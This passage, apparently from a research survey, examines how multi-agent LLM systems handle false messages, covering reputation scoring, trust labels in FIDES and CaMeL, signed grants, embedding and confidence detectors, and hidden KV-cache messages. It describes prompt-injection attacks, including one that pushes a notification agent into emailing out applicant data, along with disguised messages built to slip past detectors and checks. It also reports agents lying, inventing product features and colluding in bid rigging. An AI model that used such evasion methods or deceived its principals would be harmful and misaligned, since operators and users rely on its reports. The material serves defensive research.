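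Jøsang and Ismail had suggested giving more weight to feedback on expensive transactions, a partial remedy that Kerr and Cohen's version of the beta system left out. If B counts each $20 as one unit of feedback, the first false claim of $5,000 adds 250 bad units, and A's score falls to 99/350, or 0.28. B would refuse the second claim, but it would already have paid the first.

Basic Trunits, one of the five systems, can also stop sellers who cheat on large sales. A seller needs enough units of trust to cover the value of a sale, and the system holds those units until the buyer reports back. Under this system, these cheaters earned only 35% as much as honest sellers. But the system gave every new seller some units, so sellers who cheated, abandoned their accounts and opened new ones earned almost three times as much as honest sellers. Reputation therefore needs identities that are hard to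 replace. A signing key alone does not provide one, because anyone can generate another key.

Jøsang and Ismail also give older feedback less weight, so that the score reflects a change in behaviour sooner. If each new outcome reduces the weight of all earlier ones by a tenth, a consistently honest agent's score levels off at 0.92, and one lie cuts it to 0.83. But a liar's score also recovers quickly.

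*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a more cautious design. It keeps a separate score for each subject, so an agent with an excellent record in coding still starts at 0.5 in medicine. Without new evidence, a score moves halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days. For high-stakes decisions, the design uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval, so five correct claims out of five give a score of only 0.57. But 98 out of 98 give 0.96, so A would still pass B's limit unless the designer treated large refunds as a separate subject.

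Weighting votes by reputation can also make the result worse. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of ten agents solving a geometry problem, where three liars with high reputations outweigh seven honest agents. If each liar has a weight of 0.9 and each honest agent 0.35, the liars win by 2.7 to 2.45, whereas a plain majority vote would have given the right answer.

MiniRep combines an agent's record with an assessment of its current answer. The assessment comes from a small language model and a comparison with the other answers. A cap limits the total influence of agents that run on the same underlying model. Zhang and colleagues tested MiniRep with ten agents, three of them malicious, on sets of 100 tasks. Across 112 attack conditions in mathematics, it averaged 62% correct, compared with 54% for the best rival, the beta system. In programming tasks where agents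 built a reputation before attacking, it beat the best rival in five of eight conditions, but by only one to three percentage points. As with SAC, the check on the current answer depends on a model being able to assess the task.

All these scores also depend on someone finding out afterwards which claims were true. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution* requires an outside party to settle each outcome before a score changes. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers a marketplace where nobody can do this and the only evidence is customers' complaints. The sellers are language-model agents that write their own product descriptions. Even when told to be honest, sellers that had to compete invented product features in 63–80% of listings.

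Yang and colleagues assume that customers examine a trusted seller's claims less closely, so each lie produces fewer complaints as the seller's reputation rises. Their remedy is a penalty that grows with reputation:

```
penalty = c × (1 + 3.6 × reputation) × (complaint rate − 0.075)
```

Reputation runs from 0 to 1, and *c* sets the overall severity. There is no penalty while the complaint rate is below 7.5%, which protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. Above that, the penalty for the same complaint rate is 4.6 times as large for a seller with a perfect reputation as for one with none. In simulations, this policy gave better results for customers and honest sellers than the others Yang and colleagues compared. They derived the figure of 3.6 from an assumption about how scrutiny declines, and did not measure that decline.

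A false approval may not lead to a complaint. A customer who receives an undeserved refund has no reason to object, so A's reputation keeps rising until someone at the shop compares the payments with what Alice approved.

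## Limiting what an unverified message can cause

Evidence, screening and voting are all meant to stop B from believing false messages. Some security researchers instead assume that B will sometimes believe them, and try to limit what those messages can cause. For example, a shop's software might let an unconfirmed message open a support ticket but not move money.

### Labels for trusted and untrusted data

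This approach is older than AI agents. In 1977 the computer scientist Kenneth Biba published a model for protecting data integrity. *SPA* (2026) states Biba's central rule that data of low integrity should not influence actions that require inputs of higher integrity. *Flowsh* (2026) gives a version for language models, which allows an action only if the model's decision to take it rests entirely on trusted sources.

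Software can enforce the rule with labels. In the simplest scheme, each piece of data is either trusted (T) or untrusted (U), and anything computed from several pieces takes the worst of their labels:

```
T with T gives T
T with U gives U
U with U gives U
```

A summary of ten trusted emails and one untrusted email is labeled untrusted because it draws on the untrusted one. Ordinary code outside the language model keeps the labels, so injected text cannot change them by influencing the model.

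A label records where data came from, not whether it is true. An untrusted message may be accurate, and *Agenra* (2026) points out that a trusted search tool can return text an attacker wrote.

*LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems over Wireless Networks* (2026) proposes labelling a message's content with its verified source. The label stays with the content in the receiver's memory and in anything derived from it. B's owner could then allow messages signed by Alice, but not those signed by A, to authorise a refund.

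*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, a system built at Microsoft that applies labels to a language-model agent. Nobody can reliably tell which parts of its input a model used, so FIDES assumes it used all of them. If B's model reads A's message, FIDES treats everything the model does next as untrusted, and the software refuses to pay.

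To avoid this, FIDES stores untrusted text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name. A second model, which has no tools, can read the text and answer questions about it. The answer is still untrusted, but FIDES can restrict it to yes or no, and the owner can allow the main model to act on an answer that short. Costa and colleagues reason that a single yes or no is unlikely to contain a working prompt injection.

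But it can easily contain a false approval. If B asks "Did Alice approve this refund?", the second model reads A's message and answers yes. The exception that makes FIDES more useful therefore protects against injected instructions but not against false claims.

### From a message to a blocked action

CaMeL, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, also uses two models. According to *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026), a privileged model sees the user's request and writes a short program, but never sees untrusted content. A quarantined model reads that content but has no tools. An interpreter runs the program and records where each value came from and who may read it.

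Their example is a program that finds Bob's email address in a chat channel and tells him about a meeting. Suppose an attacker has posted a false address for Bob in the channel:

1. The privileged model writes the program before anyone reads the channel. The program has three steps: read the messages, extract Bob's address, and send "Meeting at 3pm" to that address.
2. The interpreter reads the channel and marks the messages as untrusted.
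3. The quarantined model extracts the false address. The interpreter stores it in a variable, which inherits the untrusted mark.
4. The program tries to send the message. A rule says that the recipient's address must come from a trusted source, so the interpreter refuses.

The attacker could change the address but could not add a step to the program. The rule would have stopped the message even if the address had been correct.

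CaMeL applies such rules when the program calls a tool. CaMeLoT, the extension that Nikolaou and colleagues built, examines the program before any tool runs and can reject it then.

### Security and lost tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in four simulated settings and a set of prompt injections. Against an ordinary GPT-4o agent without labels, 152 attacks succeeded. Against FIDES with its rules switched off, 21 did. With the rules on, the benchmark's scoring counted three successes, but the researchers discounted them after reading the runs, leaving none.

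They discounted an apparent success partly because the attack altered only some text, not the agent's actions. That is fair in a test of hijacking, but an attack that produces a false summary, which another agent then relies on, also alters only text. A score of zero here therefore doesn't mean that no false content got through.

The rules also stopped legitimate work. This table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed when nobody was attacking:

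| Agent | Office work | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no rules | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary agent with rules | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES with rules | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

FIDES completed 50% of tasks on average across the four settings, compared with 42% for the ordinary agent under rules and 84% for the unprotected one. Some of the loss came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or calling tools it did not need. Using a stronger model, o1, raised FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks from 41% to 68%, and current models would probably do better.

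The other losses were intended. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, for instance to schedule a payment. FIDES blocks the payment because the file is untrusted, and a better model cannot complete these tasks without breaking that rule.

CaMeL's results are similar. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's attacks. Nikolaou and colleagues ran it with Claude Haiku 4.5 and no attacks, and it completed 49 of the 97 tasks. In 22 others, the program did not do what the user had asked, and CaMeL's rules blocked most of the remaining 26.

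### When labels cross between agents

CaMeL protects a single agent, but the protection can fail when several protected agents work together. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) asked three CaMeL agents to summarise job applicants from a database and send the summary to Julie on Slack. They hid an instruction in the database to email the data to an outside address.

The database agent and the coordinator treated the text as untrusted, and their programs did not change. The coordinator then pasted the summary into its request to the notification agent, which treats the coordinator as its user. So the injected instruction arrived as part of a trusted request, and the notification agent sent the email. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering".

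Multi-CaMeL gives each request two channels, one for instructions and one for data. The receiving agent's privileged model gets only the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Multi-CaMeL completed fewer tasks, but the loss was modest for the strongest models.

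These experiments measured only whether an attacker could change what the agents did. The researchers set no rules about the data passed to tools, so a false value in the data channel could still have reached a message or a payment. The design also assumes a hierarchy in which each agent trusts instructions from the one above it. An agent working for a different company would have little reason to trust them.

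*Agentic AI Defense* (2026) tested an untrusted label on a message from one agent to another. The label stayed with the message, and the software blocked the second agent's critical tool call. This worked only when the message passed through the labelling software. If the first agent paraphrased the text over another channel, the label was lost.

Labels can also spread too far. Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated this "label creep" in *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, using 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each. They labeled some calls as sensitive and counted how many other calls picked up the label from an agent's memory or from messages passing through. These labels stood for sensitive data, but labels for untrusted data spread by the same rule.

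With five agents and four marked calls, routing everything through a central coordinator led to about 5 percentage points more marked calls than the ideal layout. A full mesh, in which every agent can contact every other directly, did as well as the ideal. But the number of links to monitor in a mesh grows from 10 with five agents to 190 with twenty. Giving all the sensitive calls to a few agents also helped.

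No layout stopped the spread completely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels. An attested record could justify removing the label from a claim about Alice's approval. Labels and evidence would then complement each other, because B could act on a claim once somebody other than A had confirmed it.

### Limits on authority

Labels restrict which data may influence an action. An owner can also limit the action itself, whatever the reason for it. Ghosh's PCM, the protocol that attaches evidence to claims, does this with *grants*. A grant specifies who may send which kind of request, within what limits and until when.

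The signer issues the first grant in any chain only after a named person has approved its exact terms, and that grant lasts at most 24 hours. Suppose Alice lets A request refunds of up to $200 on order 81 for the next hour, and allows A to delegate. A can then ask the signer to issue a narrower grant to another agent, C, say for up to $150 over the next half hour. The signer would refuse a limit of $250, a later expiry, or a grant that left out the order number. B rechecks every link in the chain, so a mistake by the signer in one of these comparisons would not by itself widen the grant.

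If B requires a grant, A can no longer invent Alice's approval. But A can still lie about why the customer deserves the money. Alice's grant would have these effects:

| A's request | Result |
|---|---|
| $500 on order 81 | Refused, over the limit |
| $120 on order 82 | Refused, wrong order |
| $120 on order 81, and the customer did return the goods | Accepted |
| $120 on order 81, and A falsely says the customer returned the goods | Accepted |
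| A second $120 on order 81 within the hour | Accepted |

The grant check treats the third and fourth requests the same because it compares the amount and order number with Alice's terms and does not examine the stated reason.

The last row is also a problem because Alice's limit applies to each request, and the grant rules don't add requests up. The replay check doesn't block the second request because it is a new message, and Alice cannot revoke the grant before it expires. To limit the total, B needs to track separately what it has paid on the order. *Agenra* includes quotas of this kind. An authorised attempt uses up quota even if the tool then fails, so an agent cannot get extra attempts by causing errors.

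AP2's *mandates*, the purchase terms that a person signs, set limits in a similar way. Each mandate has an expiry time and is tied to the key of the agent that may use it. An agent cannot raise the limit without invalidating the person's signature. According to Ghosh, version 0.2 does not let one agent pass part of its authority to another, so it suits a single shopping agent better than a team. Like a grant, a mandate limits what an agent may buy but does not check whether its reasons for buying are true.

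### Rules that make a lie useless

A well-designed procedure can also make a false message pointless. In the runs by Shekkizhar and colleagues, agents tested each other's claims only when the procedure required it, and it required a model to pass a numerical comparison before release. The trainer first committed to one version by sending its hash. The release agent then chose which positions to compare, and chose new ones after a failure. The trainer therefore could not prepare a file that was right only at the tested positions, and it gained nothing by saying that the new version was correct.

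A gate can also require a step to happen. CaMeLoT lets an owner write rules about order, such as "do not disconnect a computer from the network before asking for approval". Nikolaou and colleagues wrote seven plans that each broke a rule like this. CaMeLoT rejected all seven, while a simplified version of CaMeL rejected one. But the approval rule checks only that the plan asks for approval beforehand, so a false "yes" in reply would satisfy it.

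A *second-price* auction instead removes the reward for lying. Bidders submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a delivery slot is worth $100 to an agent. Bidding $120 instead of $100 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $100 and $120, and then the agent pays more than the slot is worth. Bidding $80 changes the result only if the best rival bid is between $80 and $100, and then the agent misses a profitable purchase. Bidding $100 is therefore never worse than bidding another amount, whatever the others bid.

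Shekkizhar and colleagues ran sealed-bid auctions in which some buyers' agents were deceptive. The rules gave the item to the highest bid that a buyer had authorised, regardless of what the agents said to each other. The deceptive agents lost to honest ones that bid their maximum.

Such rules can fail if bidders cooperate. In a separate car market, buyers' agents colluded only when the researchers encouraged them to. One agent asked another to hold back its offer so that the seller would not see two offers. With encouragement, some models colluded in almost every market, while others refused, and one called the plan bid rigging.

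A rule can also give the wrong result when its inputs are wrong. In the payment dispute over $428, the refund rule depended on a delivery postcode that the platform's agent took from the seller's agent, so following the rule led to the wrong outcome.

### Harm within the limits

The main objection to these limits is that a false message can do harm without breaking any of them. The $120 refund on false grounds stays within Alice's grant, but the shop still loses $120. Many useful tasks also consist of acting on what others report. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that agents may legitimately need to follow outside documents, and that cautious labels can prevent them from finishing such tasks. The banking results for FIDES show how much this can reduce task completion.

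Supporters of limits reply that the loss is capped and known in advance. Ghosh accepts that a hijacked agent can ask for anything its grants allow, but adds that the grant, not the agent, sets the limit. If B can pay at most five refunds a day, of up to $200 each, false messages can cost the shop at most $1,000 a day in refunds, however many there are and however convincing. The shop can weigh that figure against the burden of asking Alice every time.

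The reply is convincing for refunds, where the shop can count its losses and tolerate small ones. It is weaker for harms that have no natural unit, such as a leaked medical record, and for single permitted actions that can affect thousands of people, such as releasing faulty software. A low cap also sends more legitimate requests to a person, and Costa and colleagues warn that people who receive too many such requests tire of them and stop reading them carefully.

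Limits on actions don't protect against lies that persuade an agent not to act. In the payment dispute, the seller's agent broke no spending limit, but the buyer still didn't get a refund.

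## Can a false message be told from a true one by reading it?

If B could recognise a false approval from its text, the shop would have less need for spending limits. G-Safeguard and similar detectors try to identify false messages by looking for ones that don't fit with the others. Power companies find bad meter readings in much the same way, and the mathematics of their method shows exactly which false readings go undetected.

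### False readings in a power grid

The control centre of a power grid collects readings from many meters and uses them to estimate the state of the grid. It has more readings than unknown quantities, so it can partly check the readings against one another. Software finds the state that best fits the readings, then calculates a residual for each meter, which is the actual reading minus the reading expected in that state. If the residuals are too large overall, the software reports that at least one reading is bad.

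Suppose three equally accurate meters measure the same quantity and show 99, 100 and 101. The best estimate is their average. An attacker then adds 30 to one reading, or to all three:

| Readings | Estimate | Residuals | Sum of squared residuals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99, 100, 101 | 100 | −1, 0, 1 | 2 |
| 99, 100, 131 | 110 | −11, −10, 21 | 662 |
| 129, 130, 131 | 130 | −1, 0, 1 | 2 |

If the meters' ordinary errors have a standard deviation of 1, an alarm that goes off when the sum exceeds 6 will do so by mistake about 5% of the time. It would easily catch the single false reading. But when all three readings are false, the sum is 2, the same as before the attack, so the alarm doesn't go off even though the estimate is wrong by 30.

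Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009), in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*, proved that the same thing can happen in a grid of any size. Let *x* be the list of unknown quantities, *z* the readings and *e* the meters' ordinary errors. A table of numbers, *H*, describes how each reading depends on the state. For an attacker who wants to shift the estimate by *c*, the proof takes a few lines (with equally accurate meters):

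```
honest readings    z = Hx + e
estimate           x̂ = (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀz
false readings     z + Hc
new estimate       (HᵀH)⁻¹Hᵀ(z + Hc) = x̂ + c
new residuals      (z + Hc) − H(x̂ + c) = z − Hx̂
```

The *Hc* in the readings cancels the *Hc* in the estimate, so the residuals stay the same and changing the alarm threshold doesn't help. The false readings match a state the grid could really be in, so they agree with each other as well as the true ones did. In the example, *H* is a column of three ones and *c* is 30.

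The attacker doesn't need to control every meter. In simulations of a test grid with 1,122 meters, changing 10 was usually enough to give one chosen quantity a chosen false value. But the attacker must know *H*. In the 2011 journal version, Liu and colleagues point out that a grid's layout changes often and is normally known only to the control centre, and that many meters are in guarded places. The proof also uses a simplified, linear model of the grid, and experienced operators might notice something wrong.

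*Detecting False Data Injection Attacks on DC State Estimation* proves that protecting a set of "basic measurements" is necessary and sufficient to detect these attacks. Basic measurements are readings that are enough by themselves to work out the state. In the example, one meter is enough. If the attacker cannot change the meter showing 99, the best available forgery is 99, 130 and 131, and the sum of squares is again 662. *Moving Target Defense Against Adversarial False Data Injection Attacks In Power Grids* (2025) describes later defences that deliberately change the grid so that the attacker's knowledge goes out of date. It also notes a growing number of attacks on detectors that use machine learning.

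For the refund message, the price in the shop's own database could do the work of the protected meter, because A cannot write it.

### What an embedding detector must accept

Ordinary language has no table like *H*, so the power-grid proof doesn't carry over directly. But Zhang, Zheng and Chen (2026), in *When Embedding-Based Defenses Fail*, proved a related result for detectors that score embeddings. Suppose a detector accepts a message when its score is at least 0, and that two conditions hold:

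- Every honest message scores at least γ, the detector's margin.
- Moving an embedding by a distance *d* changes its score by at most *L* × *d*.

Then the detector must accept every message within a distance of γ/*L* from any honest message. Such a message scores at most *L* × γ/*L* = γ lower than the honest one, so its score is at least 0.

For example, if the margin is 2 and *L* is 10, the detector must accept any message within 0.2 of an honest one. A false message at a distance of 0.15 scores at least 2 − (10 × 0.15) = 0.5, so it passes.

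A designer could reduce the margin, but honest messages vary, so more of them would then set off false alarms. Training can also make the margin larger than it needs to be. If the false messages in the training data are very different from the honest ones, a detector can separate them almost perfectly with a boundary far from both. Its high accuracy in that test is then little evidence that it can detect false messages close to honest ones. The false approval in its usual words is at a distance of zero from an honest one, so no margin is small enough to exclude it.

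Zhang and colleagues tested G-Safeguard and GUARDIAN against three kinds of false message written to resemble honest ones. This table gives the percentage of correct answers from teams running on Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over the three kinds:

| | General knowledge | School arithmetic | Reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 65.0 | 87.2 | 67.0 |
| Attack, no defence | 38.8 | 58.6 | 38.3 |
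| Attack, G-Safeguard | 39.3 | 66.7 | 23.3 |
| Attack, GUARDIAN | 32.6 | 46.2 | 20.2 |
| Attack, confidence check | 52.7 | 77.7 | 56.0 |

The last row shows Zhang and colleagues' own defence, which uses the model's confidence in its words. On reasoning puzzles, both embedding detectors gave worse results than no defence, probably because they removed honest messages and kept false ones.

Results on the other two models were less dramatic. With Qwen3-4B, G-Safeguard raised accuracy on arithmetic under attack from 80.6% to 89.3%, close to the 91.2% without an attack. G-Safeguard helped in six of the nine combinations of model and subject, though in two of those six by half a point or less. GUARDIAN helped in two of the nine. So the theorem describes a real weakness, but the detectors can sometimes help against disguised messages.

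The distances between messages help to explain the failures. For one of the three kinds, the average cosine distance between a false message and an honest one was 0.156. Two honest messages that favoured different answers were 0.162 apart. A detector strict enough to remove the false messages would therefore also have removed honest disagreement. (The theorem uses straight-line distance, so these figures cannot go into its formula as they stand.)

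However, the disguised messages did less damage in these tests. On general-knowledge questions with no defence, undisguised false messages cut accuracy to 21.4%, while the disguised kinds left it between 36.6% and 40.2%. G-Safeguard raised accuracy against the undisguised messages to 42.4%. An embedding detector can therefore be useful even if attackers learn to evade it by disguising their messages.

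### Certifying agreement on meaning

In *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents*, Xu, Ounis and colleagues (2026) studied false explanations that support a correct-looking verdict. Ten agents, up to two of which could be malicious, read evidence about a claim on climate change. Each decided whether the evidence supported the claim, refuted it or was insufficient, and explained why. An ordinary certificate for such a group is a set of signatures on the winning verdict, here at least five. The researchers tried to certify the meaning of the explanations too, by requiring that the signers' explanations have similar embeddings.

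The false explanations in the main test reached the same verdict as the honest majority and cited only real evidence, but their reasoning was wrong. Counting verdicts could not expose them, so everything depended on reading the explanations. Xu, Ounis and colleagues compared several ways to do this on 200 false explanations and 400 honest ones, with each method set to flag 5% of the honest ones:

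| Method | False explanations caught |
|---|---|
| Learned encoder that compares embeddings | 0–8% |
| Overlap in the evidence cited | 0% |
| Word-based rule | 38–80% |
| GPT-4o as a judge (10 of the 50 tasks) | 10–50% |

Flagging 5% of all explanations at random would catch 5% of the false ones, so the encoder did about as well as chance. Its AUROC had been 0.99 in an easier test, where the false messages argued for a different verdict.

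The word-based rule needs no trained model. It lists the words that more than half of the other agents used, then divides the number of words the explanation shares with that list by the number of words that appear in either. The lower the result, the more suspicious the explanation. The researchers suggest that the rule did better because encoders learn to ignore differences in wording. A false explanation can keep the same topic and conclusion but get a time span or a cause wrong, which changes some of its words but barely changes its embedding.

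The encoder's other difficulty was that honest explanations varied widely. Xu, Ounis and colleagues measured the angle between each explanation's embedding and the centre of the honest ones. On ten of the tasks, the typical honest explanation was 30° from the centre, and the typical false one was between 33° and 49°, depending on its kind. But a tenth of the honest explanations were more than 57° away, so a cutoff that kept the other 90% would also accept more than half of each kind of false one.

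GPT-4o had similar trouble when it judged how well the evidence supported each explanation, because some honest agents gave poor reasons and one cited no evidence at all. The researchers conclude that no filter can work on free text from agents this varied, but their own word-based rule caught up to 80% of one kind of false explanation, which contradicts that conclusion. The rule may not stay this effective, because a liar could defeat it by using the honest agents' words to make a different claim. The researchers did not test this kind of lie.

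They also proved that certifying meaning does not let a group reach a guaranteed decision in any additional case. Let there be *n* agents, of which up to *f* are malicious. A verdict certainly has the most honest support if its lead over the runner-up is greater than *f*, because *f* liars can add at most *f* votes to it. To get a guarantee from similar explanations, the group needs a core of more than (*n* + *f*)/2 agents with the same verdict and similar reasons. But such a core already gives the verdict the lead it needs:

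```
core       > (n + f)/2
runner-up  ≤ n − core < (n − f)/2
lead       > (n + f)/2 − (n − f)/2 = f
```

With ten agents, two of them malicious, the core must have at least seven members, so at most three agents can hold another verdict. The core's verdict therefore leads by at least four, and counting verdicts would have been enough. In the experiment, both methods certified the same tasks. They certified 72% of tasks when the malicious agents wrote without seeing the honest messages, and 64% when the malicious agents could read those messages first.

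The researchers' first, weaker settings did let a false result through. In one task, five honest agents found the evidence insufficient and three thought it supported the claim. The two malicious agents voted with the three, which made a five-five tie, and the tie-breaking rule favoured "support". The certificate had five genuine signatures and similar explanations, but the wrong verdict. Requiring a lead of at least one vote fixed this.

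A company might delete the agents' explanations for privacy and keep only an embedding of their meaning in the certificate. Xu, Ounis and colleagues found that an auditor could still use the embedding to tell faithful summaries from altered ones, with an AUROC of 0.74. A hash gave 0.5, no better than chance, because any rewording changes a hash completely. At a 5% false-alarm rate, however, an auditor using the embedding would catch only 21% of the altered summaries.

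### Ten false messages in a thousand

Suppose again that one message in 100 is false, so that B receives 10 false messages in 1,000, and that the methods perform as they did in the climate test. At 5% false alarms, each method flags about 50 of the 990 honest messages:

| Method | False messages caught | False messages missed | Share of flagged messages that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned encoder | 0–0.8 | 9.2–10 | 0–1.6% |
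| Word-based rule | 3.8–8 | 2–6.2 | 7–14% |

Even at its best, the word-based rule would send Alice about 58 messages to check, 50 of them honest, and would miss two false ones. For half of the flagged messages to be false, the rule would have to catch the same eight false messages while flagging only eight honest ones, a false-alarm rate of 0.8%. A test with 400 honest explanations cannot measure such a low rate well, because it would produce only about three false alarms.

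The calculation is also generous to the reader, because it assumes that false messages look different from true ones. If A's false approvals use the same words as true ones, a reader that flags 5% of the true ones will also flag 5% of the false ones, and would catch one false message in every 2,000 messages it reads.

A flag also helps only if B acts on it. Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, tested how twelve models use answers proposed by someone else. In logic problems, models that correctly rejected a proposed answer when asked to check it still adopted it 93–100% of the time when asked to solve the problem. B's owner should therefore have ordinary software hold back flagged messages rather than leave the decision to B's model.

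### Confidence, early checks and tighter formats

Defenders of screening reply that a detector can use more than the finished text. Before each word or part of a word, a language model assigns a probability to every possible continuation. Zhang and colleagues measure the uncertainty at each step by its entropy:

```
entropy = −[p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + ...]
```

With two possible continuations, the entropy is 0.69 if they are equally likely and 0.06 if one has a probability of 99%. The defence averages the highest entropy values in a message. It then either withholds low-confidence messages or gives the receiver a confidence score and an instruction to discount uncertain messages. It gave the best accuracy under attack in all nine combinations of model and subject.

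But confidence became less informative as the agents talked. The next table gives the AUROC of each signal on the disguised messages, first when all messages circulated and then when the system withheld those with low confidence:

| Round | Embeddings, all messages | Confidence, all messages | Embeddings, some withheld | Confidence, some withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.84 |
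| 2 | 0.52 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.75 |

Honest agents began to repeat the false content, so their messages became harder to tell from the attackers'. By the third round, using confidence to tell them apart was little better than guessing unless the system had intervened from the start. Attackers also succeeded more often in teams with more connections. They got the wrong answer they wanted in 16% of cases when each possible link existed with a probability of 10%, and in 48% when the team was fully connected. A designer who wants to rely on confidence should therefore check messages in the first round and limit who can write to whom.

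These tests did not explore some limits of using confidence to detect false messages. The false messages were close to honest ones in their embeddings, but nobody had also written them to look confident. A faulty agent that reads "Alice approves all refunds under $500" in a poisoned memory file may repeat it with complete confidence. B also needs the probabilities from A's model to calculate the score. If A belongs to another company, B may not be able to get them, or may have to trust A to report them honestly.

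Another approach is to give agents less freedom in how they write. Xu, Ounis and colleagues had agents answer eight climate tasks in free text, in fixed fields and in answers of at most six words. The typical honest answer was 25° from the centre in free text but only about 1° in short answers, while the typical false answer stayed at 38–39°. When answers are short, one that differs from the others is therefore much more likely to be false, so a detector can flag it with more confidence.

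The catch rates improved less than expected from these angles. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the encoder caught 38% of false answers in free text and 50% in short answers. The word-based rule's catch rate fell from 81% to 50%, perhaps because six words leave little to compare. These differences are uncertain because each format had only 16 false answers, which were also cruder than those in the main test. When honest agents all give nearly the same short answer, a simple text comparison would work in place of the encoder.

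Tighter formats help when several agents answer the same question independently, but not when A is the only agent that spoke to Alice. If A must choose between "approved" and "not approved", a false approval is identical to a true one, without the small differences in wording that might have exposed it. Short formats therefore suit comparing answers from several agents, while a single sender's claim may be easier to judge if the sender has to explain it.

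### Messages that nobody can read

Some agents can now send each other information that isn't text. While a language model reads, it stores intermediate results in its *KV cache*, a large collection of numbers, so that it doesn't have to process the same text again. An agent can pass this cache to another agent running on the same model, and the second agent then continues almost as if it had read the text itself.

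*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) tested teams in which each specialist held part of the evidence and sent a coordinator its cache and a short visible statement. On 7,405 questions that required combining facts, a Qwen3-4B team that shared caches answered 45.0% exactly right, compared with 24.4% for a team that shared only text. The caches totaled about 134 megabytes per question. Gains like this give developers a reason to adopt hidden messages.

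A checker that reads only the visible statements cannot tell whether the caches match them. When Brito and Baquero replaced part of one specialist's cache with random numbers, the 4B team got almost every answer wrong. A check on the size of the numbers caught crude changes like this one. But as in the power grid, an attacker can choose false data that passes the test. The check caught none of the changes designed to keep the numbers at their normal size, and on a smaller benchmark of 65 questions, those changes cut exact answers from 32.3% to 7.7%.

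Their successful defence authenticates the cache without interpreting it. The specialist's software computes an HMAC over a hash of the cache, the visible statement and the identities of the specialist and the model. The coordinator accepted all 774 honest caches and rejected all 295 altered in transit. The HMAC protects only against changes in transit. A malicious specialist can still produce a misleading cache and authenticate it correctly, and no human or text-based checker can read what it told the coordinator.

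### A test that would settle it

Reading cannot distinguish a false message from a true one with identical wording. A filter based on wording may also fail when an attacker can choose the wording. In *Proof-of-Execution Memory*, Rahman and Kim (2026) found that such a filter gave no protection against reworded false notes in an agent's memory and blocked 33–50% of legitimate work. They also found that checking the notes against a separate log of executed actions stopped every false note with no false alarms.

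Researchers do not yet know how often false messages differ from true ones in practice, or whether the difference survives once liars know about the detector. A good test would collect agents' claims about their own actions, such as "the refund tests passed", and use software logs of those actions to determine which claims were true. Each false message would be paired with a true one from the same model, on the same kind of task and in the same format, so that a detector could not succeed by recognising the topic or the writer's style.

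The false messages should include honest mistakes and deliberate lies. The runs recorded by Shekkizhar and colleagues could supply the mistakes, because their logs show which claims had no matching action. A separate team that knows how the detector works should write the lies after the detector is finished. Xu, Ounis and colleagues say they would next try a liar that copies the honest agents' vocabulary but changes what it means.

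The test would also need many true messages. With 10,000, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% would mean ten false alarms, enough for a rough measurement. If a detector caught most mistakes at that rate but few lies, developers could use it to monitor faulty agents but would still need records or limits to guard against malicious ones. If it flagged false messages no more often than their true counterparts, it would be getting no useful information from the text, and B would have to get its evidence elsewhere.

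## Does discussion among agents correct a false claim or spread it?

In the earlier price-check example, three agents each erred 10% of the time. Their majority was wrong 2.8% of the time if they checked independently, but 10% of the time if they all relied on A. If they shared a source on half of their questions, the majority would be wrong 6.4% of the time.

One misled agent makes the vote much less reliable. If false information makes one of the three agents always wrong, the vote fails whenever either of the other two errs, which has probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If two are always wrong, the vote always fails.

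These figures are for agents that vote without talking. If they talk first, an honest agent with a good argument might persuade a misled majority, but a misled agent might also persuade an honest one.

### Why agents make the same mistakes

Copies of one language model learned from the same data, so they tend to get the same questions wrong. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) compared a majority vote over three answers from the same model with a single answer. The vote changed accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. If the errors had been independent, a model that is right 80% of the time on two-choice questions would have gained almost 10 points (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896).

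If C and D pass on A's claim that Alice approved a refund, B receives three reports, but all three rely on A's word.

### Honest agents with a false document

Becker and colleagues studied teams in which every agent tries to be honest but some have read something false. They used 1,142 questions of three kinds: filling a blank in a sentence, judging whether most people would call an action ethical, and answering factual questions that require several steps. For each question, a Llama model wrote a false statement that supported a wrong answer, then rewrote it in eight styles, including rumour, satire and conspiracy theory. The dataset, MINT, contains 10,278 passages.

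The researchers tested three models with downloadable weights: Llama-3.3-70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B. A relevant false passage lowered a single agent's accuracy by 12 to 43 points, depending on the model and the task. Irrelevant or empty passages usually lowered it by at most 6 points, so extra text alone did not explain the loss. The style of the passage made little difference.

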